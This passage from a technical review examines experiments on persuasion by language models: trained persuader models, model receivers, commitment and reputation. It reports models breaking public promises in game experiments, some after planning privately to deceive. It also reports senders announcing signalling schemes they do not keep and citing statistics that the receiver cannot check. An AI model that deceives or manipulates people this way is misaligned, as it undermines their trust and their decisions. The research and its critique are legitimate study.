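| Sender | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
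| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | −0.01 | 0.21 |

Cheng and You report DeepSeek-R1's gains as 3.3 and 18.1 percent of the scale. They divide the gains by seven, but a seven-point scale has only six steps, so 3.8 and 21 percent would be more accurate. Even the best sender moved the receiver by less than a quarter of a point in one round.

Newer models have since replaced the three large senders, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. Models from different developers still differ in persuasiveness, at least when the audience is human. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven more recent models in survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

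### Training a three-billion-parameter sender

Cheng and You then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on about 2,700 instances. The sender writes an argument, the receiver responds with a score, and the training algorithm makes arguments that earned a high reward more likely. Only the sender's weights change, so the receiver, unlike the employer in Li and colleagues' search, cannot learn to distrust a sender that has learned to exploit it.

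Training used two algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO limits how far each update can move the model. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and rewards each by how it compares with the others. In both, a small penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

The reward is the persuasion gain. The printed formula for the payoff at the prior uses the best payoff the sender could get from any stance, which would make a positive reward impossible, but the accompanying text shows that this is a mistake. The sender can't change the receiver's starting point, so subtracting the payoff at that point doesn't affect which argument is best, and the sender learns to get the highest final score.

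With the Llama receiver, training with either algorithm raised the average gain in three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38. The increase is equivalent to one extra step on the scale for about one claim in six. In one round, the gain barely changed, from −0.01 to 0.03. The trained model's gain in three rounds is still well below GPT-4o's and less than a third of DeepSeek-R1's.

In one sample exchange, the claim is that ice melts into liquid water when sufficiently heated. The receiver starts out neutral, although it adds that this is probably "a basic scientific fact". The untrained sender writes a short paragraph about thermodynamics, and the receiver stays neutral. The PPO-trained sender writes several paragraphs until it runs out of space, and the receiver begins to lean towards the claim. One paragraph wrongly states that the melting point rises as the ice gets hotter.

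Cheng and You say that trained senders include more information and more calibration, and offer these examples as illustrations. The ice example does include more information, but the sender may simply have learned that longer answers get higher scores, which would explain the example equally well. Comparing trained and untrained senders at equal length would help separate these explanations.

The example also shows that a gain can depend on a bad starting point. Most people would give this claim a 7 before reading anything, so the sender would have nothing to gain. Anthropic used similar facts as a control. It showed people arguments against claims such as "water freezes at 0°C", and their opinions barely changed.

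### Who is listening matters more than who is speaking

Cheng and You tested the trained sender on two receivers it had not been trained with, and DeepSeek-R1 on several receivers.

| Receiver | Rounds | Untrained 3B sender | After PPO | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
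| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

The improvement from training carries over to the other receivers. Cheng and You take this as a sign that the sender has not merely learned the quirks of the Llama receiver. This seems reasonable, although all three receivers are small models of similar age and may share some quirks.

Changing the receiver affects the gain much more than changing the sender. In one round, replacing the untrained 3B sender with DeepSeek-R1 adds 0.24 when the receiver is Llama, while keeping the untrained sender and replacing Llama with Mistral adds 1.22. The untrained sender with Mistral gets five times the gain of the best sender with Llama. With Qwen or Mistral as the receiver, the trained 3B model matches or nearly matches DeepSeek-R1 in one round. A benchmark using either receiver would therefore have shown little difference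 between a small trained model and a frontier model of its day.

The benefit of conversation also depends on the receiver. Cheng and You conclude that persuasive power grows disproportionately when a model can adapt over several rounds, but this growth appears with only one of their four receivers, Llama-3.1-8B, which they used for most of the experiments. When the number of rounds triples, DeepSeek-R1's gain with that receiver rises more than fivefold. The gain rises less than threefold with the larger Llama-3.3-70B, from 0.24 to 0.63, and by less than a quarter with Mistral.

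Mistral's large shifts could come from a habit of agreeing with whatever it has just read. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, guard against this by asking the receiver about both the claim and its opposite. They rate agreement with each from 0 to 4 and compute

*S* = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8.

A receiver that agrees equally with both scores 0.5, no matter how strongly it agrees. Cheng and You's benchmark has no such correction, so some of its gains may come from the receiver's tendency to agree.

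Han and colleagues also found that training a sender against one receiver can make it less persuasive with another. They trained 3B senders with PPO against a Qwen receiver and tested them on other receivers, including Microsoft's Phi-4. With Phi-4, ordinary reinforcement learning made a Llama-based sender more persuasive on all three test sets but a Qwen-based sender less persuasive on all three. On one set, the Qwen-based sender's persuasion gain fell from 23 to 17 percentage points. Their full method, which also has the sender predict objections and estimate how strongly the receiver holds each one, returned the Qwen-based sender to about its pre-training level.

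### Later attempts at training

A single score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which of the sender's messages helped. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, also reward the sender after each turn. In a temporary copy of the conversation, they ask the receiver three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is becoming more open to the proposal. The difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" measures the receiver's attitude, and the reward is the change in this measure since the last turn. The sender never sees the questions or answers.

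The receiver in this experiment, Qwen3-14B, plays a person with a hidden reason for resisting a proposal, such as a dislike of pressure, and ends up accepting it, rejecting it or leaving it open. A trained 4B sender won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8 percent for the best version trained only on outcomes and 25.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 without special training. Liu and colleagues explain that GRPO learns nothing when all the sampled conversations for a scenario end the same way. Something similar may have slowed Cheng and You's one-round training, since the Llama receiver rarely changed its score.

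Giving the turn-by-turn reward twice the weight made the results worse. The receiver's measured attitude ended up just as favourable, but the best sender trained this way won full acceptance in only 30 percent of scenarios. In the letter game, changing the employer's belief benefits the sender only if the belief crosses the hiring threshold, and the same seems to hold here.

The acceptance rate depended on the receiver in this experiment too. On a subset of 60 scenarios, the trained sender's acceptance rate was 52 percent with the receiver it had trained on, 75 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5.

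One remedy is to train senders against a variety of receivers. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had small models act as prosecutors in cases from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Some senders trained only against receivers meant to follow Bayes' rule. Others trained against a mixture that included receivers who cling to their first impression or overreact to evidence. Senders trained on the mixture changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more on average, even when GPT-5-mini was the receiver. The case studies suggest that these senders learned to stress causal links, anticipate counterarguments and use weak evidence more carefully.

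The receivers in all of these training results are models, but there is some evidence that training also makes models more persuasive to people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a small open model that became at least as persuasive as much larger frontier models after the institute trained a reward model for persuasion.

### Forty-five people judge the receiver

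The benchmark depends on the receiver behaving sensibly, so Cheng and You recruited 45 people to check whether the receiver did. The participants read 149 three-round conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B. After each round, they said whether the receiver's opinion had moved in a reasonable direction and rated how reasonable the size of the change was, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable).

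| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction judged reasonable | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Average rating of the size | 4.82 | 4.95 | 5.05 |

All of these figures are significantly above 50 percent or the scale's midpoint of 4. But 50 percent is easy to exceed when the wording of a question encourages people to answer yes. The instructions also said that becoming more supportive, becoming more opposed and not changing could each be reasonable, depending on the message. Even so, participants objected to the direction in nearly a quarter of first rounds.

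Cheng and You conclude that the receiver's flaws come mostly from excessive caution, poor use of new evidence and a picture of the world that differs from people's, rather than from violations of Bayesian reasoning. The participants' ratings can't rule out such violations, because whether an update follows Bayes' rule depends on how likely the sender was to write that message in each state, which the participants couldn't know. The check also covered only one pair of models and did not include Mistral, the receiver whose large shifts most need explaining.

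Cheng and You acknowledge some of these problems, including that the receivers do not update perfectly and that it is hard to measure whether their updates are rational. They quote a participant who complained that the receiver kept asking questions the sender had just answered. They also point out that persuasion can change what people want instead of what they believe, which their framework does not cover. This matters for a claim about what the law should allow, since two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about it.

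There was already reason to doubt models as judges of persuasion. In 2024, Anthropic tried to replace its human raters with models, but the models' persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with people's. Anthropic suggested that the models might be too willing to agree with any argument. Cheng and colleagues later found that the order of the evidence affected the verdicts of all six models they tested, even when the models were told to follow Bayes' rule. Llama-3.1-8B was among the least reliable at following a specified rule.

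### How far can a Bayesian receiver move?

A Bayesian receiver's posteriors must average to its prior. On a seven-point scale, this limits the average persuasion gain, but the limit depends on how the receiver turns a belief into a score.

Suppose each claim has a correct score between 1 and 7, and the receiver is unsure of that score and is penalized by the square of its error. If it could report any number, its best report would be its posterior mean, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Posterior means average to the prior mean, so the average gain would be exactly zero, no matter how skilled the sender was.

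A receiver that must give a whole number rounds its posterior mean, and the sender can gain only from this rounding. Let *m*₀ be the prior mean and *m* the posterior mean after a message. Assume that halves round up, which favours the sender.

1. The first report is more than *m*₀ − 1/2, since rounding down takes off less than half a point.
2. Each later report is at most *m* + 1/2.
3. The posterior means average to *m*₀, so the later reports average at most *m*₀ + 1/2.
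4. The average gain is therefore less than (*m*₀ + 1/2) − (*m*₀ − 1/2) = 1.

A sender can get close to this limit if the prior mean is just below a rounding point. Suppose it is 4.49, so the receiver first reports 4. If 99 messages in 100 raise the mean to 4.5 and the other lowers it to 3.5, the average is still 4.49, but the receiver now reports 5 in 99 cases and 4 in the other, an average gain of 0.99. A receiver whose prior mean is exactly 4.5 already reports 5, so the sender can gain nothing. If prior means are spread evenly between these extremes, even a perfect sender gains no more than half a point on average.

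Extra rounds don't raise the limit, because a Bayesian ends up with the same belief after three messages as after one message containing all three. The final posteriors must still average to the prior.

DeepSeek-R1's gain of 0.23 in one round with the Llama receiver is well within the limit, but its gain of 1.27 in three rounds is not. Neither is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain of 1.04, nor any gain with Mistral, including the untrained 3B model's. Qwen's one-round gain of 0.71 is possible only if many of its prior means happened to be just below a rounding point.

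There are three ways to explain the larger gains, and the first is a different penalty. If the penalty is the size of the error instead of its square, the receiver's best report is the posterior median. A receiver that puts 51 percent on a correct score of 1 and 49 percent on 7 therefore reports 1. A sender can raise the receiver's probability of 7 to 51 percent about 96 times in 100 and lower it to zero otherwise. The reports then average about 6.8, a gain of almost six points. The gain is large because, as in the letter game, a small change in belief can cross the threshold that determines the receiver's choice.

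Another possibility is that the receiver's prior is wrong. Posteriors average to the prior only if the states occur as often as the receiver expects. A receiver that starts out neutral about melting ice and every other elementary fact could move from 4 to 7 on all of them by reasoning correctly. If the claims in the test set are right more often than the receiver expects, arguments for them should raise its score on average.

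The last explanation is that the receiver does not update like a Bayesian. If a rational receiver knows that the sender will argue for the claim whether or not it is true, it should expect a good argument and lower its score if the argument is weak. A receiver that counts every argument in favour as a reason to agree will gradually raise its score. The human ratings cannot rule this out, because each update may look reasonable by itself.

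Having the sender argue against each claim as well as for it would help distinguish these explanations. If the receiver had simply underrated true claims, honest arguments against them should do poorly, whereas if it moves towards whatever position the sender takes, arguments on both sides should persuade it.

### The missing state and the missing penalty

Deciding among these explanations requires knowing the receiver's penalty, which Cheng and You do not specify. Their formal model includes a general loss function that measures how well the receiver's stance reflects the true state. In the prompts in their appendix, they tell the receiver only that its utility is highest when its opinion is "correct based on the knowledge you have". That could mean squared error, absolute error or a reward for an exact match, which lead to very different limits.

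The setup also lacks a defined state. The printed prompt tells the sender that it knows the true state or has informative signals about it, but then supplies only the claim and the conversation so far. The sender knows whatever it learned in training, and the receiver may well know much the same. Without defined states there is no prior over them, so nobody can use Cheng and You's formula to calculate the best possible gain and compare their reported gains with it.

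The sender is also not bound to a signalling scheme. It sees the claim, writes the most persuasive argument it can and never announces how it would have argued if the facts were different. The paper's formal statement of the sender's problem requires posteriors to average to the prior, but the training reward does not. Only a Bayesian receiver could enforce this requirement. The prompt describes the receiver as a Bayesian decision-maker who is "not naive or easily manipulated", but the required format has the receiver write its score before its reasoning.

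The experiment is therefore closer to cheap talk than to Bayesian persuasion. In one sample conversation, DeepSeek-R1 supports its case with precise statistics on sentencing and suicide risk. The receiver can't check them, but calls them "particularly striking" and accepts them.

### Two signs of strategic behaviour

Cheng and You offer two further results as evidence that the models behave as the theory predicts. The first concerns the receiver's prior. They expect persuasion to work best when the prior is intermediate, because a firmly opposed receiver is hard to move. They measured the receiver model's confidence in a claim by the probabilities the model assigns to its own output, and found that gains were generally larger when confidence was medium to high.

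The results agree only partly with theory. In the letter game, the professor's best gain rises with the prior until the prior reaches one half, then drops to zero because the employer hires everyone anyway. The game therefore does not predict large gains at high priors. A different payoff could produce a different pattern, but without a specified payoff the theory gives no exact prediction to test. Many receivers that do not follow Bayes' rule would also be harder to persuade when they are firmly opposed.

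The second result concerns how much information the sender reveals. Cheng and You measure semantic similarity, or how close in meaning the messages are to one another. They use it in place of the measure they would prefer, which is how much each message reduces uncertainty about the state, given the conversation so far (the conditional mutual information). Larger models' messages became less similar as the conversation went on, which Cheng and You interpret as more sophisticated signalling.

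Similarity between messages is a poor substitute for mutual information. "I recommend this student" and "I do not recommend this student" are very similar sentences, but the choice between them can reveal the state completely. A sender that changed the subject in every message would score as highly varied while revealing nothing. Mutual information also requires a state that varies and messages that vary with it, whereas here the sender argues for the same claim throughout. Cheng and You cite the economist Jeffrey Ely's theory for the three-round game, but in that theory the state changes at a random moment and the sender delays the news. Nothing changes in these debates except what the two models have said. Lower similarity more likely shows that larger models repeat themselves less, which is useful in an argument and may well explain part of their advantage.

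## Commitment: announcing a scheme and keeping to it

Senders gain a lot from commitment. In the letter game, the professor earns 2/3 per student with a binding scheme and nothing without one. A language model has no obvious way to bind itself to a scheme, so experimenters have to supply the commitment, imitate it or do without it.

*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitment assumption into three parts: the sender chooses a signalling scheme before the game starts, truthfully tells the receiver the scheme, and then draws its messages from it. Experiments that include "commitment" often cover only some of these parts. In some, the experimenter shows the receiver the scheme, as Li and colleagues did when they copied the professor's writing style into the employer's prompt. In others, the sender describes its own scheme and the receiver has to rely on that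 description. To test whether a sender keeps to its announced scheme, an experiment must allow the sender to depart from it.

A model could describe a scheme perfectly and then ignore it, or follow one it never mentioned, as may have happened in Li and colleagues' test without commitment.

### A sender who admits to lying sometimes

In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the sender explain its scheme within a single persuasive message. The sender says it might be either an honest type, which reports the state truthfully, or a dishonest type, which says whatever is most persuasive. In one example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance the seller is lying.

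The receiver can turn this story into a signalling scheme by averaging what the two types would say. If *q* is the probability of the dishonest type, the chance of message *m* in state *w* is

π(*m* | *w*) = (1 − *q*) π_honest(*m* | *w*) + *q* π_dishonest(*m* | *w*).

The honest type never praises a bad car and the dishonest type always does, so the false-report rate here is just *q*, or 0.8.

In a fuller example, Alice wants her neighbour Bob, a traditional farmer, to try vertical farming. It succeeds with probability 0.8. Bob gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails, so his expected payoff from trying it is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and without further information he refuses. Alice's scheme is to report good prospects whenever the method would succeed and 30 percent of the time when it would fail. After a good report, the probability of success is

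0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.93,

and Bob's expected payoff from accepting is 0.93 × 1 − 0.07 × 5, or about 0.58. Alice's message explains the two states, describes her possible types, reports good prospects and then does this calculation for Bob.

The numbers came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3. Alice could do better with a different scheme, because Bob would follow her reports at any false-report rate up to 0.8. At that rate she would persuade him 96 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent at a rate of 0.3.

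### What the narration adds

He and colleagues tested two styles of message. The semi-formal style includes the calculation, while the plain style makes the same argument in ordinary prose. They compared these with messages from a naive sender, told only to persuade, and a "strong" sender, which used standard appeals or another strategic principle, such as Nash equilibrium. Eight models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5, acted as senders in 100 everyday scenarios, and five of them also acted as receivers. In half of the conditions, the sender was given the probabilities and payoffs, and the receiver was given its own payoffs. In the other half, both got only the story. The average acceptance rates were as follows.

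| Message | Numbers supplied | Story only |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-formal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Plain | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Naive | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Strong | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The large gap in the middle column comes partly from a difference in information. The receiver knows that a failure would cost it far more than a success would earn, but the naive sender doesn't have the probabilities that could reassure it. The naive sender's prompt also rules out adding any benefits of the proposal. The semi-formal sender's prompt has the same rule but calls for showing the expected benefits from its calculation. In the right-hand column, which is a fairer comparison, the semi-formal style gains only two or three points over the baselines, while the plain style gains twelve or thirteen.

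Even these gains need not come from announcing a scheme. When He and colleagues deleted the scheme from DeepSeek-V3.1's semi-formal messages, acceptance fell from 0.98 to 0.95, whereas deleting the payoffs and the updated probability lowered it to 0.88. In the plain style, deleting the scheme lowered acceptance from 0.83 to 0.78. DeepSeek's naive messages were accepted at a rate of only 0.58, so the scheme, which stands in for commitment, accounts for little of the advantage over them. In theory it should account for nearly all of it, because Bob can't work out what a good report means without knowing how often Alice gives one falsely. With the scheme deleted, the receivers apparently accepted the 93 percent figure without being able to check it.

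Acceptance also depended heavily on the receiver's prompt. When DeepSeek sent plain messages to another copy of itself, with the numbers supplied, the receiver accepted 93 percent of the time if its prompt explained Bayesian persuasion and 23 percent if it did not.

The method is easy to teach. When He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on about 1,700 of DeepSeek's successful messages, Qwen's acceptance rate with semi-formal messages rose from 0.51 to 0.95.

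They also asked 25 volunteers with backgrounds in AI research to compare pairs of messages on persuasiveness, credibility and three other qualities. The two Bayesian styles received 398 of 625 votes, or 64 percent, but this overstates the preference because one of the five pairings compared two Bayesian messages. If each pairing received 125 votes, the Bayesian messages received 273 of the other 500, or 55 percent.

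### Why would anyone believe it?

Nothing in the experiment forces Alice to keep to the 30 percent. A sender who planned to report good prospects every time would announce the same scheme to Bob, since admitting to some dishonesty sounds candid and makes the report more convincing. A liar faces no penalty for this admission, so a Bayesian receiver should treat the announcement as cheap talk, just like the report that follows it.

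As far as the printed prompts show, the senders could not have followed their schemes, because they weren't told the true state. The prompt tells the sender not to reveal the current state, but the sample set-up gives only the probabilities of the states. If Alice followed her scheme, she would report poor prospects 14 percent of the time, and Bob would then refuse. But DeepSeek and GPT-5 both averaged 98 percent acceptance with semi-formal messages, which suggests that they reported good news almost every time. If Alice always reports good news, the probability of success stays at 0.8 after her report, and Bob loses 0.2 on average by accepting. His arithmetic is correct, but he uses the wrong false-report rate.

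He and colleagues describe their method as a "one-turn rhetorical tactic", which seems right. Some volunteers said they had not checked the calculations but found that the numbers made the message look reasonable, "like a teacher working through a problem on the blackboard". A careful receiver would find the narration credible only if something outside the message supported it, such as a published prompt that the receiver can test, a record of past reports or a penalty for false ones.

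### When the receiver can commit too

A sender may not get the whole combined payoff even when its scheme is fully credible. In the letter game, if the professor recommends every strong student, the professor earns (1 + 2*f*)/3 and the employer earns (1 − 2*f*)/3, where *f* is the false-report rate. The total is always 2/3, so the professor's choice of *f* between 0 and 1/2 only changes how it is divided. The two split it equally if the professor is honest (*f* = 0), and the professor gets all of it under the professor's optimal scheme (*f* = 1/2).

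Lin and colleagues compare Bayesian persuasion to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. If the employer could commit first, it could announce that it would follow the letters only if its own payoff was at least as high as the professor's. Only honest letters would meet that condition, so the professor would have to choose between 1/3 and nothing. Half of the professor's usual 2/3 therefore comes from knowing the students' quality, and the other half from committing first.

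The employer's threat also has a credibility problem. If the professor ignores it and announces a rate of 0.4, the employer would earn 0.07 per student by following the letters and would lose this by refusing. Refusing could still benefit the employer in a long relationship, as with Li and colleagues' repeat employer.

To test these ideas, Lin and colleagues used language models as equilibrium solvers. They told the models to be rational and self-interested and had them negotiate in 87 settings, 12 times each. Some settings were pure bargaining, such as splitting coins, and others were persuasion, such as grading students or selling products. In the 62 settings where theory gives a known answer, the answers of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with theory at 0.89 and 0.85, which Lin and colleagues judged good enough to proceed. The correlations for three chat models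 were only 0.28 to 0.49.

They then turned to long-term persuasion, which has no agreed solution. They predicted that it would resemble bargaining. A player who always proposes should take nearly everything, and players who take turns should split the total equally. Both models' results correlated with this prediction at about 0.93. The reported significance levels match a standard test on only six settings, so the evidence is weaker than a reader might assume from the number 87. The table shows the average payoff of whoever made the final proposal, for o3 in the purely mathematical version.

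| Who proposes | Bargaining | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same player | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Players take turns | 0.40 | 0.49 |

When one player always proposed, that player got almost the full 2/3. In the letter game, a payoff of 0.66 corresponds to a false-report rate of about 0.49, so o3 came very close to the optimal scheme when it was given the game in mathematical form.

Taking turns reduced the advantage, but in persuasion it moved the average only about halfway to the equal split of 0.33. Lin and colleagues mention that ten of twelve runs ended near 0.33 and two near 0.66, which fits the bargaining average but not the persuasion average. If the persuasion runs also ended at one of these two values, the proposer took everything in about half of them.

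These results concern bargaining power and don't test trustworthiness, because the players have to carry out any scheme they agree on. The models' training data may also include the textbook solutions to both kinds of game.

### Promises about actions

Other experiments do let models break their promises, though these promises are about actions rather than signals. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) reported that nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke public promises in 56.6 percent of cases on average. The rates ranged from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

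The models played six one-shot games. In one, each player has five tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally. With three players, a token in the pool returns half a token to the player who contributed it, so each player earns the most by keeping all five. The model reads what it has "publicly announced" and what the others have announced, then chooses in private. The prompt tells it to maximise its own payout and sets no penalty for breaking a promise.

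Shi and colleagues assigned these promises to the models so that every model would face the same choices, and they covered every possible combination. Because of this, a model that ignored its promise completely would break it half of the time in the three games with two actions and five-sixths of the time in the three games with six, for an average of 66.7 percent. GPT-5-mini broke its promises at exactly this rate with three, four and five players. Most of the other models were somewhat below it, so an assigned promise seems to have influenced them only a little.

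The models' written reasoning is also consistent with indifference. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and for most models, the majority showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. They conclude that the main problem is unreflective payoff maximisation rather than deliberate deception. They also found that models took profitable deviations 73 percent of the time when this did not hurt the group, but only 38 percent when it did.

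### Promises the models make themselves

A follow-up in July, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models choose their own announcements. Groups of five players played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, chose its action in private and then rated how much it trusted each of the others. The table shows how often models broke their announcements when all five players were the same model.

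| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15% (joint project) | 97% (shared restaurant bill) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (joint project) | 62% (volunteering) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% (fishing) | 99% (crowded bar) |

The game mattered as much as the model. In the joint project, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so players have good reason to tell each other what they will do. In the restaurant game, players split the bill equally, and each does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do.

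In the cases with the highest rates, the model had already planned privately to break more than 90 percent of the announcements it broke. But the planning prompt asked separately what the model intended to do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the answers could differ. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 percent of its broken announcements.

Repetition sometimes made the announcements truthful without making the players more cooperative. When GPT and Claude shared a restaurant bill, nearly 90 percent of their first announcements were false, because they promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but each still earned 2 per round, when each could have earned 3 if they had all ordered the cheap dish.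 Groups of Llama models broke nearly every promise but earned 3 each, because they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one.

In mixed groups, a model that acted on the others' announcements could earn little. A single Llama among four Claude models earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude models earned 2.62 each. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others promised to, and the Claude models then ordered the expensive one.

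### From actions to signals

A promise to order the cheap dish has clearly been kept or broken by the end of the meal, but no single letter can break a promise to recommend half of the weak students. If the professor recommends every weak student, an employer who learns their quality should become suspicious after about five, because the promised scheme would produce five such recommendations in a row only 3 percent of the time. If the professor recommends 60 percent, the employer needs to see about 150 weak students to have a good chance of noticing. The employer also has to find out the quality of students it never hired. A model that breaks promises about signals can therefore go undetected for much longer than one that breaks promises about which dish it will order.

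A sender does not have to be perfectly reliable. Arieli and Stewart mention a model by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) in which the sender can sometimes change the message freely. In the letter game, suppose the announced scheme binds with probability *r*, and the professor otherwise recommends everyone. If the announced false-report rate is *f*, the actual rate is *rf* + (1 − *r*), and the employer follows the letters as long as the actual rate is at most one half.

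If *r* is 0.75, the professor can announce a rate of 1/3. The actual rate is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the professor still earns 2/3. If *r* is 0.5, the professor has to promise complete honesty but again earns 2/3. Below that, no promise helps and the payoff falls to zero. The sender must therefore be reliable at least half of the time, and the receiver must know this. The promise-breaking rates above are over one half in some games and under it in others, so they don't show whether a model would be reliable enough as a professor.

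A quota might work better than a promise. Dai and colleagues cite work by Lin and Liu (2024) on senders who can change their strategy only if the overall mix of messages stays the same. In the letter game, the employer could agree to accept 200 recommendations for every 300 students, and would only need to count the letters. The professor earns 1 per hire whoever the student is, so under the quota the professor would gain nothing by recommending a weak student in place of a strong one, but would also have no positive reason to put the strong students first.

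### Reputation as a substitute

A sender who expects to meet more receivers has another reason to be truthful. The GLEE benchmark (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) includes a 20-round persuasion game. In each round, a seller learns whether a product is good or bad and sends the buyer a message. The buyer then decides whether to buy at a price of 1. The seller earns 1 per sale. A good product is worth *v* to the buyer and a bad one is worth nothing, so a buyer who purchases gains *v* − 1 or loses 1, multiplied by a scale factor.

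If a share *p* of products is good, the best binding scheme recommends every good product and recommends a bad one with probability

*p*(*v* − 1)/(1 − *p*), or 1 if that is smaller.

When *p* = 1/3 and *v* = 2, this is the letter game, and the probability is one half. In a single round without commitment, the seller's messages carry no information. Shapira and colleagues cite theoretical work by Best and Quigley (2024) in which reputation in a repeated game plays a role similar to that of commitment.

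Arieli and Stewart say more cautiously that reputation can give the sender the commitment payoff, at least approximately, under some conditions. The letter game shows why conditions are necessary. Suppose the professor deals each time with a new employer, who sees all past letters and how good the students were, but not the professor's coin tosses. Let *V* be the highest average payoff the professor can get in any equilibrium.

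1. An employer hires on a recommendation only if the professor turns away at least some weak students.
2. The professor does so willingly only if, counting future business, turning a weak student away pays at least as well as recommending one.
3. The professor's payoff is therefore the same as if they turned away the weak student every time. In the current round, that policy earns at most 1 for a strong student and 0 for a weak one, an average of 1/3.
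4. Later rounds are worth at most *V* on average. *V* is therefore no more than a weighted average of 1/3 and *V*, so it cannot be above 1/3.

However patient the professor is, a good record can sustain honesty at best, not the profitable scheme with its 50 percent of false reports, because employers can't tell a false report that the scheme permits from one that it forbids. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) similarly assumes that later buyers who see a seller's record cannot perfectly monitor how the seller randomises. The professor could earn more by tossing the coin in public, or if employers thought the scheme might really be binding.

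Buyers can also give up on a seller permanently. In an example in *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), a seller announces a scheme that leads to a sale 60 percent of the time. The buyer compares the results with what the scheme predicts and may conclude that the seller is using a different one. If it does, it never buys again, and the seller earns nothing from then on. A run of bad luck could have the same effect on a seller who kept to the scheme. In *Reputation-based Persuasion Platforms* (2023), the punishment comes instead from a platform, which observes whether users are satisfied and can impose an irreversible penalty on the sender.

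### What happened in the benchmark

Shapira and colleagues ran about 13,500 persuasion games between 13 models from 2024 and early 2025. In some, the same buyer stayed for all 20 rounds and saw the full history. In others, a new buyer arrived each round and saw only how often earlier buyers had bought and how often they had bought a bad product. A buyer who plays only once has no reason to punish the seller for past lies, a point *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) makes about one-time receivers in general. But a poor record can still make that buyer suspicious.

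The table gives results for sellers who knew how much the buyer valued a good product, in percentage points relative to the first row. The margins of error are about 2.5 points.

| Buyer | Seller's message | Good products sold | Bad products refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same buyer | Two-valued signal | 0 | 0 |
| New buyer each round | Two-valued signal | −5.7 | −0.7 |
| Same buyer | Free text | −13.6 | −12.7 |
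| New buyer each round | Free text | −24.7 | −22.7 |

With free text, a lasting relationship helped both sides, because the buyer bought more of the good products and refused more of the bad ones. With two-valued signals, buyers refused about as many bad products whether or not the relationship lasted. This is some evidence of a reputation effect, but a lasting buyer also has a much more informative history than a new one, which could explain the difference without any change in the seller's behaviour.

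In many of the games, the seller also had little need for a reputation. A buyer who hears nothing from the seller expects to gain *pv* − 1, and buys if this is positive. Shapira and colleagues tested ten combinations of *p* and *v* in which half or four-fifths of the products are good, and the expected gain is zero or more in seven of them. The best scheme in those seven is to recommend everything, so a seller who does this may be playing perfectly. If the buyer refuses a product that turns out to be bad, it may still have made a mistake given what it knew.

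*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses the same data and measures protection against deception by the share of bad products that buyers refuse. But this share depends on both the seller's honesty and the buyer's caution. A very suspicious buyer refuses every product, good or bad, so the share can be high even when the seller is dishonest. The seller's false-report rate in each round would be more informative, because a strategic seller should be truthful early, while a good record is still useful, and recommend every product in the last round. If both players know that there are 20 rounds, the buyer should expect this and ignore the last message. The seller then has no reason to be honest in the 19th round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

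The choice of model made little difference to the seller's earnings. Earnings for all 13 models were within about 6.5 points of each other, with margins of error of 2.4 points. The human sellers in the study earned clearly more than any of the models.

### Letting the sender back out

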